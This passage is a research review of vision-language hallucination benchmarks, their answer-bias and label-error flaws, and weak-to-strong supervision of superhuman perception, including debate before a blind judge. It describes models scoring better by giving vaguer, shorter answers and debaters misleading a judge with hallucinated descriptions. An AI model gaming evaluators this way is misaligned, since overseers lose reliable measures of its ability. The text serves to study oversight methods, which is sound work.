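Methods that reduce hallucination don't always reduce coverage, however. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a method that hides a few misleading parts of the image from the model. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the paper reports that this method had the lowest AMBER hallucination rate of those compared, with coverage slightly above the original model's 51.0%. Most of the competing methods lowered coverage.

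### Yes-or-no questions and the habit of saying "no"

A model can raise its score on yes-or-no questions by changing how often it says "yes", though not by leaving objects out. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows this for VCD, a method that compares a model's predictions for an image with its predictions for a distorted copy. On one set of POPE questions, half of the correct answers were "yes", but the model said "yes" only 39% of the time. VCD raised that to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already said "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised that to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

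Preference training made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" less often. On POPE's random questions, RLAIF-V answered "yes" 33.5% of the time, down from 40.6% for the original model, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee then added a constant to the original model's preference for "yes" over "no", so that it answered "yes" exactly as often as each trained model. This reproduced the accuracy of all four trained models to within 0.8 points. Training therefore changed the models' POPE results mostly by changing how readily they answered "yes".

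AMBER's accuracy figures hide a similar shift. AMBER also reports an F1 score for its yes-or-no questions, with "no" as the positive answer. If $A$ is the accuracy, the share of all questions to which the model correctly answered "no" is

$$\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)},$$

and its other correct answers were "yes". The accuracy and F1 scores that Yu and colleagues published then give this breakdown:

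| Model | Correct "no" | Correct "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.2% | 27.3% | 73.5% |
| After feedback from LLaVA-NeXT | 63.2% | 13.6% | 76.8% |
| OmniLMM | 57.5% | 29.0% | 86.5% |
| After its own feedback | 59.9% | 28.1% | 88.0% |

The 7B student's accuracy on AMBER rose by 3.3 points even though its correct "yes" answers fell by half, because at least 63% of AMBER's questions have the answer "no". This also explains how the student could get worse on POPE, where "yes" and "no" are equally common. Its AMBER gain is therefore weak evidence of better vision. OmniLMM's smaller gain from self-feedback is more convincing because its balance of answers changed very little.

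### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO annotations, which contain mistakes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked all 500 photographs in the most common version of POPE. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". For example, the original annotators had labeled parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle.

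These errors give models credit for some hallucinations, such as mistaking the same parsley for broccoli. After the correction, most models had nearly twice as many false "yes" answers on the random questions. In the ranking of 17 models by average F1 score, InternVL2.5 26B fell from first to tenth, while the 78B version rose from twelfth to second.

When a model is already accurate, wrong labels can account for most of its apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the image. On POPE, 234 of these answers disagreed with the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were clearly wrong.

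The label errors probably exaggerate RLAIF-V's loss on POPE, since some of its additional "no" answers may have been right. But even by the corrected labels, the answer to at least 38.6% of the random questions is "yes", and RLAIF-V answers "yes" to only 33.5%.

CHAIR also relies on MSCOCO labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that many objects are missing from the annotations, often because one label covers a whole group in a crowded scene. This matters less for CHAIR than for counting, because CHAIR depends only on whether an image contains any object of a given kind. But if no object of that kind is labeled, a model that correctly mentions one is scored as hallucinating. Models are more likely to mention an unlabeled object if it is there, so the label error rate among these mentions is probably well above the 1.7% that Neuhaus and Hein found.

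### Graders that can't check the image

MMHal-Bench covers more than objects, but its grader, GPT-4, gets only a reference answer and object labels, not the image. Yu and colleagues consider this incomplete information the main weakness. When they asked a person to check 100 comparisons based on GPT-4's scores, the person agreed with 85. GPT-4 may treat a correct but unlisted detail as a hallucination, which would again favor answers that say less.

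RLAIF-V reduced hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench from 61 to 31 out of 96, a drop too large for random grading errors to explain. Differences of two or three answers between methods, which papers often present as progress, are very weak evidence that one method is better.

Scores may also be biased when the grader is related to the model that labeled the training data. Silkie, for example, learned from GPT-4V's ratings, so a GPT-4 grader may share some of the preferences Silkie learned. This is less of a risk for RLAIF-V, whose feedback came from LLaVA-NeXT. CHAIR avoids this bias by using fixed labels, but CHAIR-DPO was trained with a reward based on CHAIR. AMBER is therefore a fairer test of CHAIR-DPO, and 1.6 points of its 4.4-point improvement there remained at equal coverage.

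### How strong is the evidence for real gains?

Human ratings are the best evidence that false statements became less common. On MHumanEval, the 7B student hallucinated in 65 of 146 answers, down from 98 before training.

The raters recorded only whether an answer contained a hallucination, so a model can also score better by saying less. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, it has about a 65% chance of containing an error. With seven such claims, the chance is about 52%. No one has published human ratings of these students at equal coverage.

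Yu and colleagues' RefoMB benchmark helps here, because it measures the overall quality of answers as well as their accuracy. These are the win rates against GPT-4V on the 261 test questions:

| Model | Fewer hallucinations than GPT-4V | Better overall than GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.8% | 15.5% |
| After feedback from LLaVA-NeXT | 44.4% | 18.2% |
| OmniLMM | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| After its own feedback | 54.8% | 25.9% |

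If the students had only become vaguer, their overall quality should have fallen. LLaVA-1.5's quality rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. OmniLMM's gain is large enough to suggest that self-feedback made its answers more accurate without making them less useful.

Results on benchmarks of general ability are mixed. Lee found no significant change on MMStar for any of the four trained models. However, the original LLaVA-1.5 scores only 33% on this test, and guessing would give about 25%, so scores had little room to fall. The lack of a significant change is therefore weak evidence that training did no harm.

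Other tests show losses. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on Yu and colleagues' released data. Ordinary DPO lowered its MME perception score by 9%, from 1,496.7 to 1,356.7. Their own method, which also teaches the student to prefer the real image and instruction over edited ones, lowered it by 7%. Xiong and colleagues found nearly the same drop for Yu and colleagues' finished student.

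MME asks yes-or-no questions, so part of this loss may come from the same reluctance to say "yes". That reluctance can't explain the sharp fall that Nam and Jeong measured on CV-Bench, which is multiple choice. The student may have lost some visual ability or become worse at answering in the required format. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests conversation, rose from 60.6 to 66.4 with ordinary DPO and to 69.3 with their method.

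The reduction in hallucination also appears when other groups repeat the training. In Wu and colleagues' run with ordinary DPO, the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination fell from 52.3% to 19.1%. As described earlier, OmniLMM's preference pairs lowered the rate in several other models. These results rule out a fluke in one training run, but they don't show whether the models see better or are only more cautious, because preference pairs can teach both and Object HalBench rewards both.

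### Do the results apply to current models?

LLaVA-1.5 invented objects in more than half of its detailed descriptions, so even rough feedback could correct many errors. Newer models have less room to improve on these tests. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models already answer more than 90% of both kinds of POPE question correctly, even with corrected labels. Yu and colleagues themselves describe the hallucination of common objects as "mostly eliminated". The gains on LLaVA-1.5 are therefore a poor guide to how much the same feedback would improve a current model.

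Vision is still a weak point, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images and some with text alone. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

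Prompts that test visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these prompts than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often start by misreading the image. The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it depends on how many of the prompts test vision. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so its results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

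Two other tests from November 2026 support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 short questions about images, all chosen to be easy for people. *TuringSpace* (2026) asked models to solve interactive puzzles by clicking and dragging objects in three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across the models tested, 57.1% of the failures came from misreading the screen, most often by misjudging depth, and 35.5% came from errors in reasoning.

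These mistakes differ from the ones preference training reduced in LLaVA-1.5. The models usually detect the mugs but miscount them or get their positions wrong. None of these tests trained a model on feedback, so they don't show whether a peer's verdicts would help. But such training could easily reward caution here too. A model that miscounts the mugs can avoid the error in a free description by writing "several mugs". A claim checker would find nothing false in that, and training on its verdicts could make vague wording more common without improving the model's counting.

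## What do these results imply for supervising perception beyond human ability?

People can tell when a model miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture because they can count the mugs themselves, but they can't check a system this way when it detects things in images that people cannot perceive. Training a stronger vision-language model with a weaker judge may simulate that problem, with the judge standing in for people and the stronger model for the system they would have to supervise.

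The optimistic case is that a person who couldn't write or grade a system's full description of an image could still check many of the short claims in it. Some verdicts would be wrong, but training can average out random mistakes. The system could then become better than its labelers, as LLaVA-1.5 probably did when it slightly overtook its labeler on hallucination. People could also use each improved system to help them check the next.

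Using this feedback to supervise perception beyond human ability only works if people can check individual claims and are right about them more often than not, and if the system already has the ability the feedback is meant to bring out. Medical images are a good place to test these conditions because neural networks can already detect things in them that specialists can't.

### Sex in a photograph of the retina

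Doctors have examined the retina since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to do this using photographs from 284,335 patients. In two separate groups of patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen man had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The networks also estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age.

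Splitting an answer into claims doesn't help here, since "male" is already a single claim. Breaking down the evidence for the claim might help more. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that networks relied on, and ophthalmologists found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps don't show how the disc differs between men and women. They also came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that reached 0.97.

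Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues got further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023) by training their own network to recognize sex and using visualizations of how it decided to list 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these held up on 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held up on another 400. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of the upper retina on the side of the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

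Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance. After a brief training session, their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations. Part of this superhuman ability can therefore be broken down into differences that people can check.

However, the researchers needed each patient's recorded sex to tell which of the 14 differences were real. The five real ones may also explain only part of the network's accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to predict sex from features people can measure, such as blood vessel angles and optic disc shape. That attempt reached an AUC of only 0.78 in young adults, though this may be partly because the sample was small. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus,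 and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

In principle, partial checks can be enough for training, because a judge only has to be right more than half the time. The untrained ophthalmologists were right about half the time, so their verdicts would have added nothing, but the trained ophthalmologists' verdicts could have helped.

But the trained ophthalmologists' mistakes would no longer be random. One who judges sex by the length of the blood vessels will mislabel men with short vessels every time, and a student trained on those labels may learn to measure vessels instead of recognizing sex.

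### Race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks' AUC on X-rays from other hospitals was between 0.91 and 0.98.

They also tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body type gave 0.65. No single region was responsible, and one ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly full accuracy. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the networks still performed well.

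Because nobody has found the features involved, a labeler can only check the prediction against the patient's self-reported race. That report can't show what the network detects, since self-reported race is a social category, not a physical property of the chest. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including those from other hospitals. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to other hospitals. The paper suggests that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

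Gichoya and colleagues' tests make a simple version of that explanation unlikely for X-rays. They don't rule it out, because the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, but that drop could have other causes, such as a smaller training set.

A model might also use a patient's race in making a diagnosis, and a doctor checking the diagnosis against the same X-ray couldn't tell. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, which could reveal a pattern that no single diagnosis shows.

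### Where the analogy breaks down

The retina and X-ray networks became superhuman by training on outside records, not on the judgments of people who couldn't see the feature. Their results show that the problem is real, but not that feedback from weaker observers can solve it.

The feedback experiments mostly concern everyday objects such as benches and forks. LLaVA-NeXT can usually detect these objects, though it makes mistakes, whereas the untrained ophthalmologists could not detect sex at all. People can also label benches and forks easily, which is how researchers know the students improved. If people couldn't see the feature, researchers couldn't use their ratings to tell whether training had worked.

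The students may also have drawn mostly on what they learned in pretraining. In Goel and colleagues' language experiments, a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right. It can't have learned those answers from the supervisor, which shows how much pretraining can contribute. A model that has seen millions of captioned benches can draw on those examples, but human captions don't mention features people can't see. The model may therefore never have learned to put such features into words, even if its encoder registers them.

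Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze this dependence mathematically in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their simplified setting, the right answer to an input $x$ depends on a single direction $v_*$, as $y=f(v_*^\top x)$. Pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most, and the student starts from that direction. The supervisor labels the data using a direction that is only partly aligned with $v_*$.

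If the student starts from a random direction instead, it learns almost nothing, even from true labels. This result assumes a hard enough task and a number of examples that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If pretraining puts the student close enough to $v_*$, there is a limit on its expected squared distance from $v_*$, and with enough training this limit approaches

$$D_\infty=\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}.$$

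Here $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ reflects the noise in them, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training on true labels would pull the student toward $v_*$. $\phi$ is the most that the supervisor's consistent errors can shift the average training step. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but more examples from the same supervisor don't reduce the second.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student beats every useful supervisor. If the supervisor's direction is also close to $v_*$, the theorem's conditions put it within $\phi/\mu$ of $v_*$, and $D_\infty$ is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. The student is sure to end up closer to $v_*$ than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region where the student starts.

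Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two language models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters acted as supervisors, labeling which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. Students trained on these labels from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints succeeded, and the gains then leveled off.

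A student's success correlated closely with how well a simple classifier could read the right answers from the model's internal states ($R^2$ was about 0.90 in one case). This is partly expected, because the student was itself a simple classifier on top of a frozen model. The experiments involved no images, and the theory replaces pretraining with a much simpler procedure.

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, provide some evidence from images. Small image classifiers labeled 345 kinds of everyday object in several visual styles, and CLIP trained on their labels. Unlike the feedback experiments, this one included a ceiling run on true labels, so it is possible to calculate the performance gap recovered:

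| Style | Weak labeler | CLIP, weak labels | CLIP, true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 67.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 90% |
| Clip art | 67.2% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 84% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 82% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Quick drawings from a game | 46.7% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 39% |

CLIP recovered the least on the quick drawings, which Li and colleagues believe differ a lot from its pretraining images. This result fits the theory, but the whole gap on the drawings is only 3.2 points. On ordinary photographs, the weak labeler was already within 0.3 points of the ceiling. The exact percentages are uncertain because, as they describe the procedure, the final test also includes images that CLIP trained on.

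People and models may also share errors that nobody notices. Vision-language models learn from human captions, and people then grade the results. When annotators mistake parsley for broccoli, the same mistake can appear in the training data, the model's answers and the test labels. If people can't see a feature at all, they may never discover the error.

### Measurements, instruments and debate

The most reliable way to check a claim about something people can't see in an image is with a measurement that doesn't depend on the image. Researchers can check a blood pressure prediction with a cuff, and a health forecast against what later happens to the patient. Poplin and colleagues' network predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as a standard risk calculator (0.72). But checking such forecasts takes years, and only 150 of these events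 occurred in the test group.

Records don't always show whether a model's answer is right, either. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that matched the recorded sex in 86.5% of photographs. In one photograph, the patient's recorded and genetic sex differed, and the network's answer matched the genetic sex. This could be luck, since the network disagreed with the record on roughly one photograph in seven. But scoring against the record alone would have counted that answer as a mistake.

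Where good records exist, researchers can usually train on them directly. Weak verdicts matter most where records are scarce or missing. Even then, a small set of outside measurements could show whether the verdicts are misleading the student.

Instruments can capture information that a photograph lacks. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the layers of the retina with light. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from full OCT scans. This doesn't show that people could predict sex from the scans, because networks made the predictions. A program that measures the length of blood vessels would help people more directly, because they could check it by tracing a few vessels by hand.

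Debate needs no outside record. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had pairs of vision-language models argue over questions about images on which they disagreed. Each model defended the answer it had actually given. The judge was a language model that couldn't see the image, and it read both models' descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument. For comparison, the researchers tried consultancy, in which a single model answers the judge's questions and tries to persuade it. These are the accuracies on questions where the model named in each row disagreed with another:

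| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O 7B | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D 7B | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did better than trusting even the strongest model. Under consultancy, most models persuaded the judge far more often than they were right, while in debate their success at persuading it roughly followed their accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also trained LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's written reasoning, each time testing it on a benchmark left out of training. Training on reasoning from debates raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 63.2% to 67.5%, while reasoning from consultancy raised it to 65.0%.

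The judge had no access to the image but was otherwise capable. It had 32 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion for each debater, and had learned reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Many of the questions test mathematics or college-level knowledge, so some of the gain may come from the judge's own reasoning.

Debate would be harder to judge if the dispute were only about what is in the image. If one model describes the vessels as long and the other as short, a blind judge can only compare how credible they sound. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge. In earlier text debates, the debaters could support their claims by showing the judge passages from the source. For images, a measuring program could provide similar evidence. But debate would not expose an error that both models share, because they would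 not disagree about it.

### An experiment with a feature the labeler can't see

Sex in retinal photographs would make a good test of the analogy. People can't see it without training, they can learn to see part of it, and reliable records exist. The experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers collect photographs from patients whose recorded and genetic sex agree. They hide this information from the labelers and set aside some patients for the final test, including some from another hospital.
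2. They choose a labeler that recognizes sex no better than chance, and use probes to confirm that its encoder doesn't register the difference. They choose a student whose encoder does.
3. The student describes each photograph several times and says whether the patient is male or female. The labeler's verdicts turn these answers into preference pairs.
4. Other labelers receive help with one or more of Delavari and colleagues' five differences, for example a program that measures vessel length.
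5. Copies of the student train on the same answers with pairs based on true labels, as a ceiling, and with random pairs, as a control.

Feedback from the labeler that can't see the feature should improve the student no more than the random pairs do. If both improve the student equally, the gain comes from something other than the feedback, such as practice with the format.

The labelers with partial information are the more interesting case. Suppose a labeler that relies on vessel length is right 62% of the time, its student reaches 74%, and the ceiling is 86%. The student has then recovered half of the gap between the labeler and the ceiling. To see what it learned, the researchers could test it on men with short vessels and women with long ones, where this labeler is nearly always wrong. A student that only learned to measure vessels would be wrong there too, while one that learned to recognize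 sex would often be right. With 2,000 such photographs, the standard error of the student's accuracy would be about one percentage point.

Training a second student without the relevant pretraining would test Yao and colleagues' theory, which predicts that this student should gain little from the same labels. The researchers could also have ophthalmologists do the labeling instead of models, once before they learn the five differences and once after. That would test the human side of the analogy directly, but only for a feature that someone had already thought to record.
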